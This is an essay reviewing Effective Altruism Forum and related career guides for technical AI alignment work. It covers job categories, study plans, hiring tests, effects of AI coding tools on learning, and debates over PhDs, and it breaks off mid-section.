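# Effective Altruism Forum career guides for technical AI alignment

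## The guides and the kinds of job they describe

Career guides for technical AI alignment are public articles about how to enter the field, mostly written by people who already work in it. Technical AI alignment, which many of the guides call technical AI safety, is research and engineering aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The best-known guide is Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

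The Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. It overlaps with two other sites. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning whose members have long written about the dangers of advanced AI, and the AI Alignment Forum, run by LessWrong's team, carries more technical discussion among researchers. Authors often cross-post the same text to more than one site. Rogers-Smith put his guide on LessWrong on 4 June 2022, and it also has a page on the Alignment Forum.

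The EA Forum and LessWrong have somewhat different audiences. Gabriel Mukobi's September 2022 guide got 168 points on the EA Forum and 59 on LessWrong, while a 2024 report on what employers want got 55 on the EA Forum and 140 on LessWrong. Points are a crude measure, but these scores fit the idea that people choosing a career gather on the EA Forum and people already in the field gather on LessWrong.

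Newcomers had few other places to ask. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice, estimates in its career review *AI safety technical research* that only around 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022. A field that small had no standard degree, and the people who knew how hiring worked were the ones doing it. Some of them wrote on the Forum and answered comments there. Those who thanked Rogers-Smith under his post included an early undergraduate and someone thinking of abandoning a chemistry major.

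### From Olsson's guide to the lists of 2025

Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, wrote the first of these guides in 2018, on machine-learning engineering for safety. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, published a career FAQ, and in 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic made the case for experienced programmers in "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers". Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, posted his "AI safety starter pack" on 28 March 2022. Rogers-Smith's guide came out that June, and Mukobi's "Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering" came out on 2 September. A Forum copy of the 80,000 Hours review followed on 17 July 2023.

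Later publications tend to be shorter or to be lists. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) collects 67 resources. For its *Survey results* (2025), the organisation asked 38 leaders in AI safety what they look for in a hire. By May 2026, when it was promoting a new career book, 80,000 Hours (2026) was also addressing the worry that AI would replace workers in the jobs it recommends. The old posts have stayed in circulation. 80,000 Hours' *Technical AI safety upskilling resources* still points readers to Mukobi and Andy Jones, and new LessWrong posts were linking to Rogers-Smith's guide in June 2026.

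Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, helped Rogers-Smith start his guide. Rogers-Smith said he "straight-up copied stuff" from Nanda, Shah, Olsson, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Zhang. Twelve people then gave him feedback, including Richard Ngo, Mark Xu, Andy Jones and Arden Koehler. He described the response as broadly positive, but said he would not be surprised if some people thought the guide did more harm than good, for instance by pushing readers towards or away from theory or a PhD.

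Four of the seven people Rogers-Smith copied from (Shah, Gleave, Nanda and Hendrycks) were also among his twelve reviewers. Shah, Gleave and Jacob Hilton later reviewed the 80,000 Hours article, which thanks Rogers-Smith for his help and for his guide. Advice that appears in both the guide and the article therefore comes partly from the same few people.

The guide carries a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, republished it in an edition by Rogers-Smith and Adam Jones, who made "minor updates", and released a narrated version as a podcast. The original's opening paragraph refers readers who don't know the arguments for alignment work to essays by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Richard Ngo, while the BlueDot edition refers them to a course.

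It is hard to know how much these guides influenced people's careers. The best figures come from a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its staff asked people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 11 of the 329 respondents (3%) named the EA Forum, compared with 12 mentions for LessWrong, 66 for 80,000 Hours and 82 for university groups.

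Those numbers have serious limits. Coefficient Giving found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that run training and outreach. Because it funds many of those organisations, it may have brought them to respondents' minds. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, so a guide from June 2022 had little time to affect the results. Someone who found Rogers-Smith's advice through 80,000 Hours would presumably have credited 80,000 Hours. The 3% is decent evidence that few people thought the Forum had turned them towards this work. The question did not cover whether people who had already turned towards it used the Forum's guides to plan their next step.

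### Leads and contributors

Rogers-Smith took his list of jobs almost word for word from Shah's FAQ. The list distinguishes research leads, who choose, propose and direct projects, from research contributors, who mainly carry out projects that others have proposed. It also distinguishes empirical work, which uses experiments on existing machine-learning systems, from theoretical work, which uses conceptual argument or mathematics. Professors and software engineers have separate entries.

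| Job | Task | Skills | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead, theoretical | Propose and lead projects that need a lot of thinking and writing and at most a little programming | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste; strong knowledge of alignment | Helpful but not required |
| Research contributor, theoretical | Work on theory within someone else's agenda; very few posts exist | None listed; Rogers-Smith refers readers to the employer's hiring post | None stated |
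| Research lead, empirical | Propose and lead projects that achieve or explain something new with current systems | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning; moderate programming | Not strictly required, but most leads have one |
| Research contributor, empirical | Carry out a team's projects | Strong programming and usually strong machine-learning engineering; moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment | Not required |
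| Professor | Lead a research agenda, supervise graduate students, teach | Strong research taste and knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication | Required |
| Software engineer | Build tools, such as frameworks for neural networks too large for one chip, and tidy code so that experiments run faster | Strong software engineering, already in hand or quick to gain | None stated |

Research taste, a term that recurs in the table, is skill at judging which problems are worth working on and which ideas will succeed. It matters most for theorists because they get little correction from experiments.

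The line between leads and contributors is blurry, because leads also have to execute projects and contributors also have to decide what to try next. DeepMind marked the difference with the titles "Research Scientist" and "Research Engineer", while Anthropic called everyone a "Member of Technical Staff". The distinction affects what a student should do next because people with PhDs tended to fill the lead roles.

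In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one employer for theoretical contributors, the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. A year later 80,000 Hours used the same job categories but found a few more openings, in groups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and especially among PhD students. It also thought lead roles probably do more good in general, but that personal fit matters more.

Rogers-Smith advised people to aim for software engineering roles only if they already had the skills, could learn them quickly, or thought they could become world-class in engineering and in nothing else on the list. Those with the skills did not need a background in machine learning. He quotes Anthropic as saying, "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." In a later interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Shah saw more demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

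That demand is for experienced engineers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship pairing newcomers with established researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. The job most exposed to that change is the empirical contributor's, which was the natural first job for a good programmer in 2022.

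### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) had already grouped researchers differently, by their strengths. For it, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others.

Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and use their own models of the problem to choose what to work on. Iterators are strong experimenters who run tight feedback loops and get through a lot of work. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are best at communicating or managing people and projects.

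These types do not correspond to leads and contributors. Rogers-Smith gives Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as his two examples of a research lead who sets new agendas. The MATS report classes Christiano as a Connector and Olah as an Iterator, on the view that an experimenter can develop research taste through practice. So there is more than one way to become a lead, and one is to start by doing many experiments. The 2022 list has no equivalent of Amplifiers.

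In the interviews, safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, but had little use for another Connector, since most of them existed to pursue one Connector's idea. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most needed Amplifiers. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies did. Many interviewees said something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors".

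Commenters on the Forum questioned the method. One argued that existing organisations will always report a low need for people who might found new ones, and compared the method to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The MATS side conceded that it had deliberately left founders out. This objection seems to me the most damaging, because it means that low demand for Connectors among employers does not indicate their value to the field.

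A member of Anthropic's interpretability team made a different complaint, that managers were the team's most important hire at the time and that research engineers mattered more than the report suggested. Part of the reply was that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so an organisation can need managers most urgently and still need far fewer of them than Iterators. Another part was that research engineers are mostly Iterators under another title.

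In the late-2025 interviews, employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers offered the easiest gains for anyone trying to build up the field. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, John Teichman, who conducted the new interviews, said that MATS had not formally checked, but his impression was that the three types remained sound and the emphasis was shifting.

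### Choosing by fit

Rogers-Smith leaves the jobs unranked and says a newcomer can choose between them by personal fit, meaning how good they are likely to become at the work. He reasons that although researchers disagree widely about which alignment work is valuable, most of them think good work exists on both the empirical and the theoretical side. Newcomers can form a view on particular research directions later. Someone who enjoys coding and machine learning should look at empirical work, and someone who loves theory and has a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science should look at theoretical work. He makes an exception for anyone able to lead good, novel research agendas, who he thinks should do that.

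The same reasoning can favour a job outside alignment. Rogers-Smith lists AI governance, policy, security, forecasting, grant-making and support roles, as well as work on biological risks. He says it is probably better to do great work in one of those than mediocre technical alignment work, "because impact is heavy-tailed". This means that a small number of people account for a large share of what gets done. If that is true, going from average to excellent can add more than moving to a somewhat more important field.

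He offers no data for this, and the argument depends on people being able to tell early where they might excel. He considers enjoyment a good sign, but warns against quitting at the first unhappiness because people often start to enjoy something only once they are competent at it. He also suggests asking experienced people for a frank verdict, and making a negative one easy to give by telling them how useful it would be to switch sooner. The guides add hiring tests for particular roles, which are relevant to deciding what to study.

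Being a good fit for a kind of job also doesn't create openings for it. Even a gifted Connector would have found few employers looking for one in 2024, and Rogers-Smith's rule provides little guidance on how to weigh aptitude against demand.

### People the list leaves out

One commenter under the guide thought its list of technical jobs was too narrow. The commenter pointed out that work on truthful AI soon raises questions about what counts as acceptable evidence, and that judging whether a system's output is harmful is hard in ways social scientists have long studied. The commenter also wanted the list to include specialists in human data, who hire, train and manage the people who label and evaluate what models produce. Companies can use those judgements to decide whether to deploy a model. Both points are fair, because the list sorts people largely by programming, mathematics and knowledge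 of machine learning, and none of its jobs would suit a good survey designer.

By 2025 Forum writers were complaining more broadly that the field's training programmes produce too many researchers and too few people for other jobs. They argued that fellowships select for research ability, so those who get in and stay are researchers, and some of them end up running organisations or doing advocacy, though they are better at research. In this view, people who would have been excellent at those jobs fail to get a fellowship and conclude that the field has no use for them.

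*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring. It reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate in 2026 alone. Few programmes train generalists, and operations roles are among the hardest to fill.

Job advertisements give a more mixed picture. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by Weronika Zurek, covers three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Research was the most common skill, requested in 43% of postings. Among 349 leadership roles, 8.6% asked for research and 52.4% for management. At AI companies, information security (48.7%) was more common than software engineering or research. The board's tags record only the main skills for each post, and Zurek expects that senior jobs often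 go unadvertised, so the leadership figure probably understates how much technical knowledge such roles need. The postings also don't show how many qualified people apply for each job, which is needed to assess any claim of oversupply.

Replying to the complaint on the Forum, an experienced hiring manager said they would choose a researcher over a business-school graduate for a management post, because an organisation can teach a technical person to manage people adequately but cannot easily teach a manager enough of the technical side to set priorities well. The 2024 MATS interviews give some evidence against this, since the organisations interviewed had often successfully hired Amplifiers with little previous exposure to AI safety. Both claims can be true if candidates need general technical competence but can learn about AI safety after they are hired.

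The evidence from 2025 and 2026 better fits a narrower version of the complaint. Junior researchers are plentiful, but MATS Research found that organisations cannot take on more of them because they lack senior people to supervise them. Moving out of research is not easy either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes from anecdotal reports that generalist openings also seem to draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

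## What to learn, and when to stop studying

After listing jobs, Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* sets out a programme of study, from first lessons in Python to forming an independent view of which research might reduce the risks from AI. The early steps are the same for research leads and research contributors, so newcomers can start before choosing between the two.

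### The 2022 study programme

The programme begins with Python alongside linear algebra, calculus and probability. People can follow deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) with very little maths, but Rogers-Smith expects weak foundations to cause them problems eventually. He suggests starting deep learning after about a semester of maths, then continuing with both. For deep learning, he suggests one practical course, such as fast.ai, and one conventional lecture course, such as Andrew Ng's or Yann LeCun's.

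The next step is to replicate papers by writing code that reproduces a published result. This is like implementing a new algorithm, except that the learner already knows that the method works and what good performance looks like. Rogers-Smith's easier project for language models is to train a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using someone else's code for the transformer, the architecture underlying today's language models. The harder one is to write the transformer code oneself. A learner could then fine-tune a model on human preferences, which means training it further towards answers that people rated highly.

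He would not start with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because its results are hard to reproduce. He also advises people to send a specific plan to a lab they would like to work at, and ask for comments, before spending a couple of hundred hours on replications. Publishing the code with a blog post on what they learned gives employers evidence of what they can do.

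In this plan, the learner studies more machine learning only to get into a research group, where Rogers-Smith thinks people learn most easily. For breadth, the aim is to be able to talk sensibly about the main areas and recent advances. For depth, he suggests reading ten or more of the main papers in one area, stopping when further papers add little, and doing some research, exercises or replications in that area.

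He put the main alignment course after basic deep learning. In 2022 the course was AGI Safety Fundamentals, an eight-week seminar programme that took about five hours a week. He estimated that getting fully up to date took months of full-time study, but he did not think everyone needed to do so. He thought 500 hours of active reading would be very good for anyone who could enjoy it, but a poor use of time for someone who needed research experience for a PhD application.

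The last step is for people to form their own views, by which Rogers-Smith means a detailed chain of reasoning that runs from basic beliefs about the world to a conclusion such as "this research direction might reduce the risk" and does not rest on someone else's authority. He thinks this matters because some research directions are orders of magnitude more valuable than others, and researchers disagree about which. One of his exercises is to ask researchers how their work is supposed to help, then paraphrase the answer until they agree with the paraphrase. Another is to open a blank document, set a timer for an hour and write about a single question.

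Contributors need experience with replications and leads need research experience, though both are useful in either role. Leads also need to know far more about alignment than contributors do, since they choose the projects. DeepMind was willing to talk to prospective contributors who could explain only basic ideas in the field. Rogers-Smith says such people could do useful work without detailed views of their own, but they would have to trust DeepMind to pick valuable research.

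### How many hours it takes

Gabriel Mukobi, then a student at Stanford, laid out a similar programme in *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022), with seven levels leading to a research engineering job. He guessed that each level would take at least 100 to 200 hours, about half spent reading and watching and half building.

| Level | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1. AI safety fundamentals | Finish an introductory reading group, write a short reflection and decide whether to continue |
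| 2. Software engineering | Program in Python at the level of an introductory university course; use the command line, version control and tests |
| 3. Machine learning | Understand the underlying maths; train and evaluate a simple neural network |
| 4. Deep learning | Write the basic training algorithms from scratch; complete one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5. Transformers | Write a model such as GPT-2 from scratch and check its output against a reference version |
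| 6. Reimplementing papers | Reproduce the main contribution of at least five papers |
| 7. Original experiments | Draft at least five research questions, then carry out research and share the results |

The total is 700 to 1,400 hours, which Mukobi converted to 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. At 40 hours a week, it would take four to eight months. He acknowledged that he was not yet a research engineer and had not done everything on the list, which he had compiled from other guides and conversations with people in the field. He called the division into levels "kind of fake" and told readers to return to earlier levels and move on whenever their time would be better spent elsewhere.

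Mukobi's estimate for Level 6 looks low. A commenter read it as 10 to 20 hours to reproduce each paper, and pointed to a published account of a replication that took 220 hours. Five papers at that rate would take 1,100 hours, most of the time allotted to the entire plan. Part of the gap is probably because Mukobi wanted only the key contribution of each paper reproduced.

In *AI safety starter pack* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn claimed that two to three hours a week on his recommended material would give a person a good understanding of the field within a year, or in about three months for someone who already knew machine learning. A year at that pace is roughly 100 to 150 hours, about what Mukobi allows for Level 1. The two estimates agree because Hobbhahn means understanding the debates and research directions. He was writing for people who, as he once had, put off starting because they thought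 they had to commit fully or not at all.

### Tests of readiness

Rogers-Smith collected three tests that learners in 2022 could use to compare themselves with what employers said they wanted. DeepMind was probably interested in interviewing anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Andy Jones of Anthropic asked whether a person could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. A staff member at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said that anyone who could implement a transformer in PyTorch, a standard programming library, should probably already be talking to Redwood.

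The tests set very different standards. Redwood's test corresponds to Mukobi's Level 5. Jones's test described someone Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in the first week. Rogers-Smith warned readers not to use it to judge whether they could become that person.

Theorists had no equivalent, and Rogers-Smith admitted that he did not really know how to test for theoretical ability. He proposed spending about 50 hours reading on one alignment topic, then another 50 or so trying to say something new and interesting about it. If the topic was mathematical and this proved too hard, a learner could summarise existing work instead. He told people not to be discouraged if they had little to say, because the exercise was meant to show whether they enjoyed the work and whether it felt productive. It is a reasonable way to find that out, but a weak test of talent. Some later Forum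 advice is stricter and treats a beginner's conceptual research as useless until it leads to code or a proof.

All of these tests predate AI agents that can write a transformer, so having one in a repository no longer shows that its owner could write it. Current hiring pages also emphasise such exercises less. Anthropic wrote in autumn 2026 that, for its Fellows programme, it cares much more about research ability than credentials, and that applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience. Redwood Research lists a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and collaboration, and, for technical roles, experience with machine learning and software engineering. Neither page includes a task readers could try at home to check whether they are ready.

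Employers advertising for senior research engineers still ask for substantial experience training transformers. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS Research found that employers still valued bootcamp-style training in machine learning. They also wanted people who could find their way around a large production codebase, coordinate with other teams, and judge how carefully to write code based on how long it would be used. Replicating papers alone teaches few of those skills. Career advisers now say that most jobs in the field require only knowing what a transformer is and why it matters, but they make an exception for research-heavy roles.

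### Learning to program when AI writes the code

If agents write much of the code, a beginner might reasonably skip programming and study something else. David Africa's argument in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) partly supports this choice. He says that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the main limits on alignment research are turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He wants the field to stop funding people for their implementation skills. He also thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement on those questions within 18 months of March 2026. Further AI progress could undermine that forecast more easily than the rest of his argument. Its 18-month span is also near the lower end of the 16 to 32 months that Mukobi's plan takes at ten hours a week.

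The employers MATS interviewed also expected research taste and judgement to become more valuable. But senior engineers have an advantage with coding agents because they can spot bad code, and people have usually learned to do this by writing and fixing a lot of code themselves.

A randomised trial gives some evidence on whether people still learn coding skills when AI helps them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes programmers learning an unfamiliar Python library, Trio, with or without an AI assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year, and they completed two coding tasks before taking a quiz. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. They averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who coded by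 hand. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions, and debugging is the skill people need most when they check an agent's work.

The group without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, and The Decoder suggests that working through them helped people understand the library. It also reports that participants could keep learning if they used the assistant only for conceptual questions. The trial was small and tested people right after a short task, so it can't show how months of working with agents affect a researcher.

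Two other studies point in a similar direction. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared people's unaided performance before and after a phase in which they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but because they chose to ask, some of the difference may be due to the kind of person who asks for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, signs of substituting AI for practice were associated with slower skill growth, but this was not the case among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The study was observational, and the paper's interpretation is that these contests select people who use AI in addition to practising.

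For someone following the 2022 programme, the evidence favours keeping the replications but doing them differently. A learner can ask an AI system to explain a paper or an error message, write the central parts of the code by hand at least once, and leave the routine code to an agent. Practice at finding faults in an agent's code is worth adding. Spending months becoming fluent in routine programming is hardest to justify, since employers expect to need less execution work from junior staff within a few years.

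### Whether to study first or start on real work

People who agree on what to learn still disagree about how long to study before attempting research. Rogers-Smith argues that most of a person's impact comes later in their career, so they should spend the first few years becoming excellent. He advises young people to go wherever they will grow fastest, even if that is outside alignment, because most good mentors work elsewhere and a strong machine-learning researcher can probably specialise in alignment later. He warns that this work could speed up AI capabilities, and that people may never switch to alignment because they can easily persuade themselves that their current research is helping.

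The opposing view is that newcomers study too much. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a research lead at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation, writes that spending three to six months only on upskilling is usually inefficient. People who start a small research project discover what they need to learn and produce something to show an employer. He makes an exception for basics such as programming. He recommends learning to code, following a guided implementation of a paper, implementing another paper alone, and then taking on an open problem that looks doable in a weekend.

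Some Forum members who teach or advise newcomers go further. When people ask which course to take next, they now tell them to take none and to make something with a deadline only weeks away. They have noticed that people who finish one course tend to look for another, because they can't tell from a course when they have learned enough. By 2025, newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, were similarly advised to spend at most a month on the basics, then a few weeks on projects lasting one to five days each.

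One objection is that making things takes free time and money, and that established organisations may ignore work by people without the right connections or credentials. Defenders of the advice concede the first point and say they are addressing people who have time to spare. They answer the second by saying that credentials matter less than outsiders believe. Even if organisations do ignore such work, that is a weak reason to do more courses, which also take time and leave people with less to show.

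The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Rogers-Smith's idea of becoming excellent is mostly working under good mentors, and he too wants people to study only until they can join a research group. The camps still differ on how soon to attempt real work and how much to value a strong long-term position. The second question depends on timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI able to transform society will arrive.

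Rogers-Smith's argument is strong if timelines are long, because two years of training are a small part of a 30-year career, and even a modest improvement in the remaining 28 years would make up for them. His premise fails if timelines are short, since the later career in which most of the impact was supposed to occur may never come. In a May 2026 podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said people should take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research within the next few years. He planned for three cases, in which AI takes anywhere from a couple of years to a few decades to outperform humans at most tasks. Someone who began Mukobi's programme in December 2026 and needed the full 1,400 hours would finish in August 2029 at ten hours a week, or in August 2027 at 40.

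The case for starting projects early depends less on timelines. Short timelines make it more urgent, but a project shows people the gaps in their knowledge however long they have. It is also a quick way to find out whether they like research. A beginner's first project is unlikely to reduce any risk by itself, so if time is short, it is valuable for helping the person get a useful job quickly. The danger with longer timelines is that someone does a string of small projects without ever learning the harder material, or settles into a niche too early, which Mukobi warns against.

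Starting a small project within weeks therefore makes sense on either view of timelines. Timelines should have more influence on the choice of the next job. Choosing one mainly for its mentors is reasonable for someone who expects decades, but someone who expects only a few years needs a job where the work already matters.

### A five-month study grant

Jay Bailey's *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* is an unusually detailed account of studying first. Bailey was a software engineer in Brisbane with three and a half years of experience and a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th, and he had completed half of the fast.ai course. In mid-2022 he began six months of study on a grant. He planned 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, with a range of 15 to 30. By the end of the year he had done a little over 400 hours, some of them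 during the early part of SERI MATS (now the MATS fellowship).

In that time Bailey took a first course in linear algebra and learned some probability and some calculus, the calculus poorly by his own account. He reproduced several reinforcement-learning algorithms, built a transformer from scratch, and worked through about three-quarters of the curriculum of Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp. He also finished AGI Safety Fundamentals with a group. This covers much of Levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 in Mukobi's scheme, which allows 400 to 800 hours for those levels. Bailey had tutors, which he says sped him up considerably.

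He changed the plan twice. He had expected to need a full linear algebra course before starting PyTorch, but people at labs he hoped to join helped him cut unnecessary prerequisites, and he learned the maths alongside the programming. After a couple of months, he switched from reinforcement learning to transformers. He thinks he probably would not have won his place on the fellowship's two-month research phase in Berkeley without that switch.

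His sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, is less encouraging about studying but more encouraging about the outcome. He got little done in Berkeley in early 2023, partly because he had focused on getting in and had no clear idea what he wanted to do there. He came to regret spending time there on his maths, since he was never going to match people with pure maths degrees. He then switched to interpretability and found that he was poorly suited to it, though his linear algebra was useful. He contributed most by taking over engineering tasks from a collaborator. In early 2023 he had turned away from evaluations, which test what AI models can do, two weeks before the release of GPT-4 persuaded many people that the area mattered. Around the end of that year, about a year and a half after the grant began, the British government's AI task force hired him to work on evaluations.

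Bailey's case shows that an experienced programmer could go from almost no machine learning to a competitive fellowship on about 400 hours of study. It is also good evidence that the maths need not come first, since one person who managed without it is enough to show that. But it does not show how much the grant helped compared with his engineering experience, his tutors or luck, and he was eventually hired partly for skills he had before he started. It also does not show how likely others are to succeed, because Bailey wrote his first account after winning the place in Berkeley, and people whose study led nowhere have less reason to publish. Estimating the odds would require the results for everyone who received such a grant, including those who never wrote about it.

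## Whether to do a PhD

An experienced programmer can get into the field after a few hundred hours of study, as Jay Bailey did. Research leads have usually trained for much longer. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith calls a PhD the default path to that role. The alternatives he mentions are working as a research engineer and gradually directing more of the research, or doing a residency, a temporary training post at an industrial lab. He thinks a great researcher as a mentor and a good environment to practise in matter most. People usually find those in a PhD, though sometimes in industry.

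### Rogers-Smith's checklist

The checklist starts with whether the reader mainly wants to do research. Anyone who would rather do machine-learning or software engineering should not do a PhD.

It then asks whether they could get into a good programme. For a decent chance at a top-20 programme in machine learning, Rogers-Smith thought applicants needed, very roughly, one workshop paper as first author and one conference paper as about third author. The conference should be a leading one, such as NeurIPS or ICML. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside these conferences, and are easier to get a paper into. The bar for a top-10 programme was higher. People who don't expect to reach it during their first degree, soon afterwards, or after 6 to 12 months of full-time research should perhaps not aim for a PhD, but he suggests they try research before ruling it out.

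Papers that come out after the application don't count, so a student on a four-year degree would need to start research in the summers after their second and third years. Rogers-Smith admits that publishing two papers by then is difficult and takes luck. He suggests that people who miss out consider spending a year or more as a research assistant.

The choice also depends on the particular PhD and the alternatives. If someone can get an engineering or research job with better mentorship, they should probably take the job. A PhD looks much better if the student can do work that helps with alignment, and worse if it ties them to a topic they have doubts about, because students often want to switch. Pay may matter too, since an engineer would probably earn more than $100,000 and grants would rarely top up a student's income to that level.

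The checklist also asks whether the person would thrive with a lot of freedom, weak incentives and possibly poor feedback. Rogers-Smith warns that research is much harder for people with depression, anxiety or ADHD, and that they need to take great care to choose a supportive supervisor.

He suggests that undecided people do some research first. Research experience also helps with applications for engineering jobs, but engineering experience helps less with PhD applications, which depend mainly on publications and reference letters. People can also apply for both and compare the offers.

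Rogers-Smith thinks most of the disagreement about PhDs is over how well they teach research taste and other skills useful for alignment. A smaller part is over how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive. If AGI is five years away, a PhD looks bad because the student probably won't do any useful work in time. If it is 15 years away, this is less of a problem.

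### Gleave's case for a PhD

In 2024, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued in detail that a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who enjoyed his own PhD.

Gleave begins by claiming that too few people in AI safety can develop a compelling new research agenda. Learning to do so typically takes around five years, because people have to try many ideas to find out which work. Testing a single idea can easily take six months. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away whether it is promising, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets useful feedback every week instead of twice a year. The student also hears the mentor's reasons, and can learn to predict the judgements of other professors and senior students. Gleave thinks students who start to disagree with their supervisor for good reasons are on their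 way to becoming research leads.

A PhD also funds students for three to five years, which he says is enough time to try two or more ambitious agendas. Engineers at companies learn to build things faster and better, but their managers often choose the research. He rates independent research even lower as training, mainly because people who do it usually lack a mentor.

This argument depends heavily on the supervisor, because weekly feedback is only valuable if the person giving it is good at predicting what will work. Gleave also concedes that a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety, and advises them to learn this at safety conferences, shared offices and internships. He expects an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit to be better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

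He does not think most people in the field need a PhD. He recommends that people who want to become very strong research contributors join a great engineering team, and he thinks a PhD has limited use for work in communications, project management, field building or operations.

One commenter said Gleave had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad methods. They said some programmes reward obscure writing, encourage students to be possessive about ideas, or even give them incentives to commit fraud. They thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research unless the student had a supervisor who does honest, clear work.

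Gleave agreed that such labs exist and advised applicants to read a supervisor's papers closely and ask current students hard questions. But he said even a PhD with a mediocre supervisor teaches basic habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. In his experience, safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring often lacks these. He had also seen many students of flawed supervisors become fine researchers, though he acknowledged the admissions process might explain much of that.

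### Training or selection

That last concession weakens the whole case. Most research leads have PhDs, but that could be because good programmes admit people who were already likely to become leads. The publication bar makes this plausible, since applicants with two papers have shown research ability before they start.

In *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, a response to Rogers-Smith's guide, Gavin Leech, a PhD student, asked whether the degree improves research taste. He put the chance at about 70% if the supervisor has good taste and is available, and about 20% if one knows nothing about the supervisor.

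One respondent put the chance of any improvement in taste at about 95% in both cases, for a recent graduate doing a PhD at UC Berkeley. The respondent added that students also learn from each other and from seeing how their own projects turn out. But any improvement is a low bar, since several years in almost any research job would probably improve someone's taste a little. The decision depends on whether a PhD improves it more than the alternative would. Another respondent, who had started a PhD, thought people could learn most of the same skills elsewhere "with less suffering".

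Leech proposed finding people who were undecided about an offer and asking them to let a lottery choose. He called the idea slow and daft, and had moral doubts about it, but it would separate the effects of training from those of selection. Personal testimony can't do this, because it doesn't show what the same people would have achieved otherwise. Some Forum members, for example, say they know dozens of people who began PhDs, most of whom regret it, while Gleave cherishes the time he spent on his.

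### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, which was online by March 2026, is by someone who started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. The author is less confident that the arguments apply in other countries.

One author argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world because AI companies and decision-makers never take them up. People inside a company can put their own solutions into practice and hear about safety problems as they arise, whereas academics often have to guess which problems matter and are under pressure to pick publishable ones. The author accepts that this objection is weaker for fundamental research, which is supposed to pay off later. The post gives no figures for how often projects inside companies succeed, so the size of the difference is unclear. Low impact from a student's papers also matters less if the main purpose of the PhD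 is training.

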